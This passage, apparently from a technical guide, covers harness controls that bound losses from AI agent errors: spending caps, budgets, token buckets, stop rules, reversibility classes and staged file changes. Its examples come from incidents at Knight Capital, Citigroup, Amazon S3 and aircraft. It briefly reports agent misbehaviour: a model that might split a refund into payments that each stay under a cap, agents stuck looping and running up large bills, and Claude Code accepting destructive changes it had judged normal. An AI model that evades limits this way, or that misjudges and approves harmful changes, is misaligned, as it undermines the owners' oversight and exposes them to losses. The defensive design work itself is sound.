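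Some calls contain no amount, but the harness can often work one out. Before it runs a command to delete customer records, it can count how many records match and refuse if there are more than 20. It can apply the same kind of check to the number of people who would receive an email or servers that would restart.

### An agent that gave away its whole balance

In February 2026, Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent that traded cryptocurrency and chatted with people on X, sent a stranger all of its holdings in a token named after the agent. The stranger had asked for a small sum for an uncle's medical treatment, according to the Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026), which names the developer as Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee.

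The reports give different dollar values for the transfer, probably because the token's price rose afterwards. *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) values it at roughly 250,000 dollars when it was made, while the figure in the Journal's headline is 441,000 dollars.

Reports also give two explanations for the error. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog relays a guess by an outsider on X that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread a raw number from a programming interface and sent 52.439 million, a thousand times too many. According to The Bitcoin Street Journal, the agent lost track of its existing balance after its session crashed, so it assumed that everything in its wallet was a recent purchase. Both accounts are second-hand, though the second is more detailed.

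In the hours after the accident, the agent kept giving tokens away, including gifts worth 500 dollars. A cap of 500 dollars per transfer would have allowed those gifts and stopped the large one, whether the agent had misread a number or forgotten a balance.

The harness has to convert the number that the wallet will send into dollars and apply the cap to the result. If the model does the conversion, the error that inflated the payment may also make it look small. The harness must also block the transaction when it cannot find a price. Citigroup's warning about the size of the basket failed because the software could not calculate the value and let the trader continue. FINRA recommends having a substitute price ready, such as the previous day's close.

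### Setting a cap from past sizes

ESMA expects firms to base their limits on quantitative data and to record how often each limit is triggered. The data to start with are the sizes of past legitimate actions. If X is the size of a legitimate action and C is the cap, then

share of legitimate actions stopped = P(X > C)

share of slips stopped, if a slip multiplies the size by k = P(X > C/k)

A lower cap raises both. Suppose the online shop paid 1,000 correct refunds last year, the largest for 380 dollars. The owner wants to catch refunds with an extra zero, so k is 10.

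| Cap in dollars | Correct refunds stopped, per 1,000 | Tenfold slips stopped, per 1,000 | Most that one wrong refund can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10 | 970 | 120 |
| 200 | 2 | 900 | 200 |
| 400 | 0 | 450 | 400 |
| 500 (the present limit) | 0 | 300 | 500 |

The present limit of 500 dollars never blocks a legitimate refund, but it misses 70% of the tenfold slips. A cap of 200 dollars would block 90% of them, and the owner would have to approve only two refunds a year by hand. Most businesses would readily choose the lower cap. Citigroup's 2-billion-dollar limit had the same problem as the 500-dollar one, but to an extreme degree. It was so far above normal orders that it would never have blocked a legitimate one, and for the same reason it let through most of an error of several thousandfold.

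A cap set at the largest legitimate request on record can still block legitimate requests. If next year's 1,000 refunds are similar to last year's 1,000, the chance that at least one exceeds last year's maximum is one half, because the largest of all 2,000 is equally likely to fall in either year. Someone will therefore need a way to approve exceptions whatever the cap is. Once that exists, there is less reason to set the cap high enough to avoid them.

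A single cap for every case is also cruder than it needs to be. For a refund, the limit can be what the customer paid for that order, minus any earlier refunds. This blocks a full refund entered at ten times the right amount and never blocks a correct refund, but it doesn't stop the agent from refunding the wrong order. In trading, the equivalent is a limit relative to a stock's normal trading volume, since an order that is trivial for a large company's stock can overwhelm the market for a small company's. Relative limits depend on records that may be missing or wrong, so a fixed cap should remain as a backup.

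The sizes of past orders and payments show what is normal, but a cap should also reflect how much the owner can afford to lose. If a shop sometimes pays suppliers 20,000 dollars but could not survive losing more than 5,000 to an error, the cap should be 5,000, and a person should approve larger payments. If the agent is new and has no history, the records of whoever did the job before it can usually be used instead.

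### Rejecting an oversized request or shrinking it

When a request exceeds the cap, the harness can reject it or reduce it to the cap and carry it out, as with clipping in robotics. The American and European rules both call for rejecting it, and for payments this is nearly always right.

An amount above the cap is a sign that something has gone wrong, and shrinking it to fit the cap hides the problem. Suppose refunds are capped at 200 dollars and the agent confuses cents with dollars, requesting 4,000 dollars instead of 40. If the harness shrinks the refund to 200, the customer receives 160 dollars too much and nobody looks into it. If the harness rejects the request, the agent can reread the order and send 40. Shrinking also causes errors when the large amount was correct. A supplier who is owed 300 dollars receives 200, while the agent's notes may record the bill as paid. If the recipient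 was wrong too, the reduced payment still goes to the wrong person.

Shortening a robot's step does less harm, because the next step can make up the difference. A payment is usually complete in itself.

When several actions belong together, carrying out only some of them can do more harm than carrying out none, as Citigroup found in May 2018. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a client wanted to move a holding of 3,516,027 shares from another bank. Citigroup had to buy and sell that number at the same moment, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its limit of 20 million euros per order. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it in two, and the first part, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction in time. The second part did not, and nobody noticed the rejected sale until the auction was over. Citigroup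 had bought 2 million shares with no matching sale, which pushed up the price. When the price fell back the next morning, the firm lost 2.7 million dollars.

The hard blocks in 2022 had a similar fault. They removed 58 stocks from the basket and let the other 291 continue, so the firm began to sell a set of shares nobody had chosen. If any part of a group of linked actions is over its limit, the harness should reject the whole group.

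Rejecting an action can also cause problems. The sale in 2018 shows that a rejection is of little use if nobody sees it. A language model does see the error message, but it may respond to "maximum 200 dollars" by sending a 400-dollar refund as two payments of 200. ESMA forbids traders from this kind of slicing. The message should therefore include an instruction to ask for approval, and the harness should add up all payments for the same order or recipient before comparing the total with the cap.

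Splitting is acceptable when something has already checked the total. After the 2018 loss, Citigroup changed its software to take account of each exchange's maximum order size, so that large but legitimate orders would no longer be rejected. ESMA accepts such slicing if the firm applies its limits to the original order as well as to each slice, and checks that the slices don't add up to more than the original. Otherwise, faulty slicing software could keep sending small orders indefinitely, and a cap on order size wouldn't stop it because each order would be within the cap. Something similar ruined the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

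## Limiting the rate and the running total of actions

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than 460 million dollars in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The trades that caused the loss averaged about 100 shares each, far too small for a cap on order size to stop.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

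In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. It installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work. From 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

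Seven servers then processed their orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. From 212 customer orders it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with 3.5 billion dollars of unwanted shares. It had also sold short 3.15 billion dollars of shares, which it did not own and had to buy back later. The loss averaged only about 115 dollars per trade.

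While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its rule on pre-trade checks (SEC, 2013).

### What a budget would have capped

Knight's unexplained trades went into an account with a position limit of 2 million dollars, but no software enforced the limit, and it was not connected to the router. Senior staff saw the position growing as the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

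The following figures are a calculation, not a finding by the SEC. Knight's unwanted positions came to 6.65 billion dollars, counting both the shares it held and those it had sold short. If they grew steadily over the 45 minutes, they grew by about 2.5 million dollars a second. Knight's final loss was 6.9% of the 6.65 billion, and the last column applies the same percentage to smaller positions.

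| Enforced limit on the position | Time to reach it | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million dollars | 0.8 seconds | 140,000 dollars |
| 200 million dollars | 81 seconds | 14 million dollars |
| None | 45 minutes | 460 million dollars |

Even a limit 100 times as high as Knight's would have prevented about 97% of the loss, and probably more, since a small position is usually cheaper to sell than a huge one.

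The software must count orders when it sends them. If it waits for the exchange to report each trade and the reports take half a second, another $1.2 million of orders go out after the position reaches the limit. The SEC criticised Knight's position limits for ignoring outstanding orders.

The number of shares in each customer's order could also have served as a tighter budget. The smaller orders sent to fill it should never have added up to more than that number. The SEC's list of missing controls includes a comparison of the orders entering and leaving the router. An agent's harness can make a similar comparison when a request such as "refund these 12 customers" implies a total.

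A limit on orders per second would have been harder to set. The router normally carried at least 1% of all US share trading, so the limit would have had to be high, and a fault could have done a lot of damage without exceeding it.

### The token bucket

A budget that never refills eventually stops an agent that has done nothing wrong. An agent that runs for months therefore also needs a limit that renews itself, and programmers often use a token bucket. Its tokens are only a count of permitted actions and have nothing to do with the access tokens that unlock online services. The harness works as follows:

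1. It starts with b tokens, which is also the most the bucket can hold.
2. It adds r tokens an hour and discards any that do not fit.
3. Before each action, it removes one token.
4. If there is no token left, it refuses the action or makes it wait.

Suppose the agent goes wrong and someone stops it T hours later. The bucket held at most b tokens when the trouble began, and at most r · T more arrived before the end. Each action used one, so the agent took at most b + r · T actions. If one action can cost at most m, then

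loss ≤ m · (b + r · T)

A token bucket's size limits how much can go wrong in a burst, and its refill rate limits how much can go wrong over a long period.

A fixed hourly quota is simpler but weaker. The harness counts actions and resets the count to zero on the hour. With a quota of 20, a faulty agent can act 20 times at 10:59 and 20 more times at 11:00, twice the quota within two minutes. A period of T hours can overlap up to ⌈T⌉ + 1 clock hours, and the agent can use the full quota in each.

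The next table compares the two for an agent that can lose 50 dollars per action. Both allow 20 actions an hour in the long run, and the bucket holds 5 tokens.

| Time until someone stops the agent | Most it can lose with an hourly quota | Most it can lose with a token bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2,000 dollars | 250 dollars |
| 1 hour | 2,000 dollars | 1,250 dollars |
| 3 hours | 4,000 dollars | 3,250 dollars |

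The simpler formula m · r · T leaves out the initial burst, so it gives 3,000 dollars for three hours. The bucket helps most when someone notices the mistake quickly. However, it also delays legitimate work, which often comes in bursts. An agent with 20 legitimate actions to take can do five immediately but needs 45 minutes for the rest.

The tokens can also stand for dollars. If the bucket holds 200 dollars and refills by 50 an hour, the agent can lose at most 200 + 50 · T dollars in T hours, however it divides the money into payments. The bucket also caps the size of each payment, because no payment can exceed what the bucket holds.

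### Budgets for mistakes that take weeks to notice

When nobody notices a mistake for weeks, a rate limit allows large losses. The online shop's agent makes about three refunds a day, and a wrong one may go unnoticed for 31 days. With a cap of 200 dollars per refund, a bucket of 10 refunds and a refill of 4 a day, the agent could lose 200 × (10 + 4 × 31) = 26,800 dollars.

A budget works better here. If the average refund is 42 dollars, the shop normally refunds about 3,500 dollars a month, so a monthly budget of 5,000 dollars would rarely block normal refunds. But a calendar month has the same weakness as a clock hour. A fault that begins late in one month can use up two months' budgets, or 10,000 dollars, before anyone notices.

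The owner can avoid this by renewing the budget only after someone has checked the accounts. The check then reveals any wrong refund before the agent gets more money, and the loss stays below 5,000 dollars however long the check takes. If the check is late, though, the agent may run out of money and leave customers waiting.

### Runaway loops in AI agents

AI agents can fail much as Knight did, by repeating a failing step and incurring a charge for a model's reply each time. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of overspending from 2023 to 2026, mostly from GitHub. Retry loops were the largest group in its wider collection, which includes missing features, with 27 of 110 reports. The largest confirmed loss was about $2,150, and one Claude Code user lost $235 in four days. Khan searched for projects with this problem, so the collection shows that it recurs but not how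 common it is.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) reports second-hand that two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days in late 2025 and ran up a bill of 47,000 dollars. That is about 180 dollars an hour, so a total budget of 500 dollars would have stopped them in under three hours. A budget of 500 dollars that refilled every day would have let them spend about 5,500 dollars over the same period.

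Ye and Tan compared eight frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. All eight could limit the number of steps and the running time, and four fully supported rate limits. They found no built-in spending limit in any of the eight, but Khan describes a way to cut off access to one of them, Amazon Bedrock, when spending passes a threshold.

A limit on steps is a poor substitute for a budget because later steps usually cost more. At each step, the model typically rereads everything so far. If the first request contains 2,000 words and each step adds 1,000, the model reads 65,000 words over ten steps and 5.15 million over a hundred, or 79 times as many. Providers charge less for text the model has recently read, so bills rise more slowly. In the coding runs that *TurnCost* (2026) analyses, cost grew with the number of steps to the power of 1.23, so doubling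 the steps multiplied the cost by about 2.3.

Khan compared ways of enforcing a budget of about half a cent. Frameworks that only counted steps spent up to 14 times the budget. Programs that checked the cost after each call went over by one call. A program that estimated the highest possible cost of each call beforehand, and refused any call that could exceed the remaining budget, never went over. With one model, the budget was too small for even a single call, so this program stayed within it by making no calls.

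Checking a call's cost beforehand can also block calls that the budget would have covered, because the estimate can be too high. Khan's default estimate set aside a median of 2.5 times the call's actual cost. The check also fails for models whose providers charge for hidden reasoning, because the caller's output limit does not control the length of that reasoning.

Agents that share a budget can overspend it even if each one checks the balance before paying. If ten agents each see one dollar left before any of them has paid, all ten may spend it. In Khan's test, agents using a shared counter with no protection against this overspent in all 30 runs. They never overspent under three designs that added protection, including a counter that only one agent could use at a time.

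### Automatic stop rules

A stop rule ends a run before its budget runs out if there are signs that something is wrong. For example, a harness can stop an agent that has made the same failing call three times. This would catch many of the loops in Khan's collection, but probably not a loop in which two agents word their questions differently each time, so the budget is still needed.

Limits on the number of steps can interrupt many harmless tasks. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a limit of five tool-using steps in a row on 60 harmless tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps, and it interrupted all 60. When the limit applied only if the text sent to the model was growing abnormally fast, it interrupted none. However, the researchers had used these same tasks to design the rule.

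They also compared a fixed budget of 10 cents per task with one that could rise to 13 or 16 cents when the harness had verified progress. The agent completed 13 of 24 tasks with the fixed budget and 22 with the extendable one. All nine tasks that the fixed budget interrupted had passed nine of their ten checkpoints. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the extendable budget was also larger, so the test cannot show whether checking progress helped. Still, setting a budget slightly too low can be very wasteful, because the owner pays for nearly the whole task and gets nothing.

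### What limits on steps cost in completed work

Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, tested step limits on 100 real software faults with three models. They set each model's limit at the number of steps that a quarter of its unrestricted runs had exceeded. Costs fell by 24% to 68%, and the models fixed about as many faults as before. A lower limit, extended once for runs that had not finished, saved another 12% to 24%.

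*Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of limit to recorded runs of a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, with much worse results. The limit saved 13% to 21% of the cost but reduced the share of faults fixed by 8 to 16 percentage points. Most of this loss came from throwing away unfinished work. If the harness instead submitted whatever the agent had written by the time it was stopped, the loss was at most 4.3 points.

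Advance warning may also explain part of the difference. Gao and Peng's agents saw how many steps they had left and could hurry, while the agents in the recorded runs did not know a limit was coming. A designer should therefore show the agent its remaining allowance and save its partial work when the allowance runs out.

The best limit depends on the task. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a limit of 60 steps cut off 112 runs, and 108 of them finished with a limit of 120. For the larger task of writing a whole software project, *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) found steady gains up to 200 steps and little beyond. On the logic puzzles in *Codoku* (2026), doubling the limits on time, cost and requests solved only 8 more of 54 cases. A limit near the usual length of a run can reduce performance a lot, while one well above it seems to have little effect.

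Yang and colleagues also tried stopping the agent once its tests had passed twice with no change to the code in between. In a planned repeat with 386 new runs, this cut the cost by 23% and the share of faults fixed by 1 percentage point, though the researchers could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points. The agent was a poor judge of when to stop. Asked after the first passed test whether it would submit, it agreed in only 6% to 7% of cases, although its code was already correct in most of the others.

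These experiments all measure money spent on the model and tasks completed. No published experiment seems to have varied how many actions an agent may take per hour and measured the resulting damage to files, accounts or customers. The case for rate limits on such actions rests on the arithmetic and on accidents in other systems.

### Amazon's missing servers

One such accident caused an outage at Amazon's storage service, S3, on 28 February 2017. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, at 9:37 in the morning an authorised employee following an established procedure ran a command to remove a few servers from a billing system. The employee mistyped one input, and the command removed many more servers than intended.

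Some of the lost servers belonged to the system that records where every stored object is. Amazon had to completely restart that system and another, which it had not done in its larger regions for years, and S3 did not work normally again until 1:54 p.m. For the first two hours, Amazon also could not update its public status page, because the update tool depended on S3.

Amazon changed the command so that it removes servers more slowly and cannot take any system below the minimum number of servers that system needs. The slower rate gives engineers time to stop a mistake, and the minimum limits the loss if they don't. Suppose a system has 100 servers and needs 70, and someone types 60 instead of 6. If the command removes two servers a minute and an engineer stops it after five minutes, the system loses 10 servers. If nobody intervenes, the command stops after removing 30, and the system keeps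 running.

The slower speed helps only if someone is watching. The minimum works without anyone watching, but it has to be right. If the number of servers needed doubles and nobody raises the minimum, the command can again take the system down.

### When the limit slows the repair

The main objection to rate limits is that they also slow down corrections. If servers start to corrupt customers' data, an engineer may need to remove 20 of them at once, but a tool limited to two a minute would take ten minutes.

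If a rate limit also slows repairs, the delay can cause as much damage as the original mistake. Suppose a shop's agent sets 60 wrong prices an hour for two hours, and each wrong price costs the shop 5 dollars for every hour it stays up. The number of wrong prices rises steadily from 0 to 120, averaging 60, so the shop loses 60 × 2 × 5 = 600 dollars. If the agent can correct only 60 prices an hour, the repair takes another two hours and the shop loses another 600 dollars. At ten times that rate, the repair would take 12 minutes and the shop would lose only 60 dollars more.

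If the limit is a token bucket, an agent that has been acting as fast as it can has also emptied the bucket, so it cannot start the repair with a burst of actions.

### Smoothness limits in robots

Robot designers often limit how quickly a command may change, because jerky movements wear out gears and spill whatever the robot is carrying. In reinforcement learning they can subtract a penalty from the reward, such as

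λ · (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)²

where aₜ is the present command, aₜ₋₁ is the one before it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 1, one jump of 10 units costs 100 points, while ten steps of 1 unit cost 10 in total, so the robot learns to spread a movement out. But the penalty is only a preference. If finishing the task earns enough reward, a jump can still be worth its cost, so anyone who needs a guarantee must also limit the change in the controller.

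A hard limit has the drawback described above, because an emergency stop is also a sudden change. Suppose an arm moves at 50 centimetres per second and its motors can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it can stop within about 6 centimetres. If a smoothness limit lets its speed change by only 2 centimetres per second at each command, then at 30 commands a second it can brake at only 0.6 metres per second squared and needs about 21 centimetres to stop. The limit should therefore apply when the arm speeds up but not when it brakes in an emergency, even if hard braking sometimes spills the cup.

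### Rate limits in aircraft

In an aircraft, a rate limit can make the whole system unstable. The motors that turn the control surfaces (the hinged parts that steer the plane) have a maximum speed of, say, 20 degrees per second. Suppose a pilot orders a surface to move 20 degrees from neutral to raise the nose, then reverses the order half a second later. By then the surface has moved 10 degrees, and it needs another half second to return to neutral. During that half second it still pushes the nose up while the pilot is trying to bring it down.

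The pilot may respond to the delay by moving the stick further, which keeps the control surface at its maximum speed for longer and increases the delay. The plane can then swing up and down with growing force. Engineers call this pilot-induced oscillation, and rate limits have contributed to nearly all the severe cases on record.

It also matters whether a rate limit discards or delays the movement it holds back. Hess and Snell distinguish a software limiter, which passes on only the permitted part of each change, from a motor that keeps moving until it reaches its target. Suppose the ordered angle of a control surface rises by 30 degrees in half a second and the limit is 30 degrees per second. The software limiter moves the surface 15 degrees and leaves it there, while the motor moves it the full 30 degrees but finishes half a second late.

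When an agent exceeds its limit, the harness can either refuse the extra actions or queue them. Refusing them leaves the work half done unless the agent reads the refusal and tries again. Queued actions may run after the agent has changed its plan, so a command to stop should also empty the queue.

### Why some errors become impossible to correct

In his lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Gunter Stein (1989) explained to control engineers why rate limits are so dangerous in some aircraft. Designers make certain fast planes unstable because this improves their performance. If the nose of such a plane rises slightly, the air pushes it up further, so a computer must keep correcting it. In the printed version, Stein (2003) points out that when the size or speed of the corrections is limited, some disturbances are too large to recover from.

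A simplified calculation shows how large. Let x be the plane's deviation in degrees, and suppose it grows by p · x degrees per second if nothing corrects it. The correction starts at zero and can strengthen by at most R each second, so after s seconds it pushes back at R · s degrees per second. By then the original deviation has grown by a factor of e^(ps), so a push at that time does only e^(−ps) as much good as the same push at the start. Adding up all the pushes gives the largest deviation that the controller can correct:

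R · ∫₀^∞ s · e^(−ps) ds = R/p²

If R is 36, the plane can recover from any deviation below 4 degrees when p is 3, but only from those below 1 degree when p is 6. With p at 6, a delay of a tenth of a second lowers the limit to 0.55 degrees.

The value of 6 comes from the X-29, an experimental American plane with forward-swept wings, in its least stable conditions. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long. In simulations that limited how fast the control surfaces could move, the plane handled small commands normally. Larger commands pushed the surfaces to that limit, and a very slight further increase sent the plane out of control. Tests with small commands would have given little warning of this.

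The Saab Gripen, a Swedish fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed while landing from an early test flight on 2 February 1989. When Stein gave the lecture that December, investigators had not published their final conclusions, but press reports attributed the crash to how the control software behaved when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, a condition called rate limiting. Rate limiting also contributed to another Gripen crash, at a display in Stockholm in 1993.

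Software can work better under a rate limit if it is designed for one. In *Stabilization of a Pitch Axis Flight Control Experiment with Input Rate Saturation*, Lauvdal and Murray found that rate limits made an ordinary controller unstable on a laboratory rig, while a controller designed for the limits kept the system stable with little loss of performance.

Most mistakes by software agents do not compound. A wrong price loses money at a fairly steady rate, so a slow repair costs more but still works. Server overload can compound, because when one server fails, the others take over its work and become more likely to fail. A limit on adding servers could therefore turn a small shortage into an outage. A designer can limit how fast an agent removes servers without limiting how fast it adds them, as long as a budget caps what the agent spends on renting them.

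### Separate limits for stopping and undoing

A command to stop an agent should never count against a rate limit or wait in a queue. The stop control also has to work when the agent's systems are failing, unlike Amazon's status page, and someone has to know when to use it. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and that they tried to repair the router while it was still sending orders.

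Undo actions need their own limit, because an agent could do damage if it had an unlimited number of them. The harness can record the earlier value whenever the agent changes something, and let the agent restore that value once. Since the agent can take at most b + r · T actions before someone stops it, it can make at most b + r · T restorations. The restorations can therefore run at full speed while the total number of changes stays bounded.

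Returning to an earlier state is not always safe. Removing Knight's new code restored the software from a few days earlier, but incoming orders now carried a setting that made the old code dangerous. It is therefore safer to stop the agent, undo one change, check the result, and then quickly undo the rest.

Some systems cannot stop safely. An unstable plane is lost within seconds if its controller switches off, so a budget or stop rule that only shuts the controller down would cause the accident it was meant to prevent. These systems need a simpler controller that can take over. The X-29, one such plane, had three computer channels for normal flight and three basic analogue ones in reserve, in case a design error disabled all the computers at once.

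## Making actions reversible

Actions differ in how fully their effects can be undone. If the shop's agent overwrites a file that the harness has saved, the harness can restore the exact earlier version. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, the shop can ask for the money back or absorb the loss, which compensates for the error without erasing it. If it emails the customer list to a stranger, the shop cannot undo the disclosure. Reversibility lowers m, the largest loss one action can cause, from the value of whatever the agent destroyed to the cost of the interruption and the repair.

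### Five classes of reversibility

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest how freely an agent should act in each. They also compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The examples in the table are for the online shop.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule | Tools in the registry |
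|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Search orders | Act freely | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state can return | Edit a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Book a courier who charges a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
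| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Change who can log in to the server | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Email the customer list to a stranger | Never act alone | 115 |

More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4, partly because the registry rates each tool by its broadest use.

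An action is R1 if someone has saved the complete earlier state, whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. The shop's price tool fails the last condition because a customer can buy a mug at the wrong price before the agent corrects it. The classes don't measure severity, so a compensable action can still do serious harm.

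MCP tools can carry labels that indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data and whether it reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes for 481 tools, and 118 (24.5%) got a different class from the one in the registry. The labels cannot express compensation, so no tool came out as R2. If a harness required approval for R2 and above, relying on the labels would let 20 tools run without the approval they need under the registry's classes, and would require approval for 41 that don't need it.

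The registry is not a reliable standard either. Sufi rated 148 of the registry's tools, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions in batches, and only 75 of these ratings matched the registry's. Of the 31 tools the registry put in R1, Sufi put one in the same class and the other 30 in a higher class. Part of the disagreement was over whether an automatic notification counts as outsiders seeing the change. But an agent may use R1 tools to change things without asking, so a designer should test that recovery works before relying on the label.

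### When undoing a change erases someone else's work

If anyone else uses a file, saving a copy before the agent edits it isn't always enough to make the edit reversible. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways to reverse an agent's edit, each on four versions of a test file. One restores the saved copy only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit. Another, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to remove only the agent's change.

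| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits the file | Works | Works | Works |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

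The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, and a colleague added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action by deleting the table also deleted the colleague's row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared it with its starting state would have passed. A test of undo must also check that later work by other people survives.

In Git, a program that records versions of files, a command to "go back one version" removed a colleague's newer version instead of the agent's. The undo command should therefore specify which version to remove, and the harness should first check that nothing newer depends on it.

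Whether an action is reversible can depend on the application. After an agent closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab brought the text back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Waghmare and Sufi chose these small tests to probe particular claims, so the results show that recovery can fail but not how often it does.

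### Holding file changes until someone approves them

Staging avoids many of these repairs by keeping the agent's changes away from the real files until a person accepts them. YoloFS, a filesystem Zhong and colleagues built for coding agents, stages changes to every file on a Linux machine.

When the agent opens a file to change it, YoloFS makes a copy in a separate store and directs the agent's reads and writes to the copy. Deleting a file only hides it from the agent. An index records whether each path leads to the original, a copy or nothing, and a journal records every change to the index. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and either commits or discards the changes. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

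The user may want to keep most of a session's work but not the result of one bad command, so YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command. YoloFS marks the place in the journal and makes a fresh copy of any file the agent changes after that point. The agent sees a list of the files each command changed and can go back to the previous snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can also reverse a mistaken undo.

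Staging does not protect files from being read. Once an agent has read a password, the password is in the text that the harness sends to the model, and restoring files will not remove it. YoloFS therefore pauses the read and asks the user, who can allow or deny it once or set a permanent rule for that file or folder. The rule applies to any command that tries to open the file, so an agent cannot get around it by using a shell.

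### How well staging worked

Claude Code reversed the damage in eight of the 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, but in the other three it saw the list of changes and accepted them. In one of the three, a script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment. The original files were intact because nobody had committed the changes, but a user who trusted the agent's judgement could have committed them.

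Zhong and colleagues also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. They counted how often the agent had to wait for the user.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Waits for the user, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS halved the interruptions for Claude Code because changes inside the project no longer needed permission. Codex did as well without YoloFS by running commands in a sandbox and asking permission only when a command needed access outside it. The figures also exclude the time a user spends reviewing the changes at the end. This could take a while after a long session, although the user can see the actual effects instead of guessing them from the command.

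The benefit is smaller when the agent does little work on private files. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of harmless office and customer-service tasks under a rule that required 1,904 approvals. Saving copies of private files beforehand would have made one of those approvals unnecessary.

### Restoring the agent's memory and restoring the world

An agent's context is the text of its instructions, actions and results so far, and it works as the agent's memory. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) contrasts this context with the state of the world. The harness can always delete the latest part of the context, but it can restore the state of the world only in part. For example, even an agent with a better model could not recall an email it had sent.

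In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a harness restores only an agent's context or only its files. Their system records the agent's context and working folder at every step. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier point, writes a note about what went wrong, and continues with the context and files from that point, plus the note. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks.

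| What the harness restores | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.2% |
| Context and files, with a note | 87.8% |
| Files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Context only, with a note | 43.9% |
| Context and files, without a note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the agent's context was worse than having no rewind. For example, an agent may delete a file, lose the record of the deletion when its context is restored, and then plan as if the file were still there. Rewinding without a note also did worse than carrying on, probably because the agent repeated the same mistake.

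The choice of restore point mattered in one task, where a wrong setting made a program overwrite six deliberately broken test files. An agent without rewind made new broken files that did not match the originals. An agent that restarted from scratch recovered the originals each time but lost its finished repairs, and it failed after 26 restarts. An agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the overwriting, kept its repairs and completed the task.

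In these tests, a checking program reported to the agent which requirement it had failed, but real work often provides no such signal. AgentRewind also restores only the working folder. It does not undo network requests or changes at outside services, though it avoids repeating them because it reads the earlier steps from its log instead of running them again.

A log of an agent's requests to an outside service is a poor guide to what happened there. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) let a change succeed at a simulated service and then dropped the reply. Two small Llama models completed 84% of the tasks without this fault, but with it they recovered in only 47% of the cases where they had shown they could do the task. Retrying blindly duplicated the change in 53% of trials, and a recovery method that relied on a log kept on the agent's side duplicated it in 52%. Of the services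 used in the 12 tasks, three recognised request identifiers, which eliminated duplicates at those services. The harness should therefore query the service for its current state before undoing or repeating an action.

### Undoing a chain of actions

Many tasks involve several services, so one failure can leave a half-finished result. An agent might book a flight and a hotel and then find no train. Database engineers handle such cases with a saga, in which every step has a compensating step. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to groups of language-model agents. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the bookings and C₁ and C₂ cancel the first two, a failure at T₃ leads to

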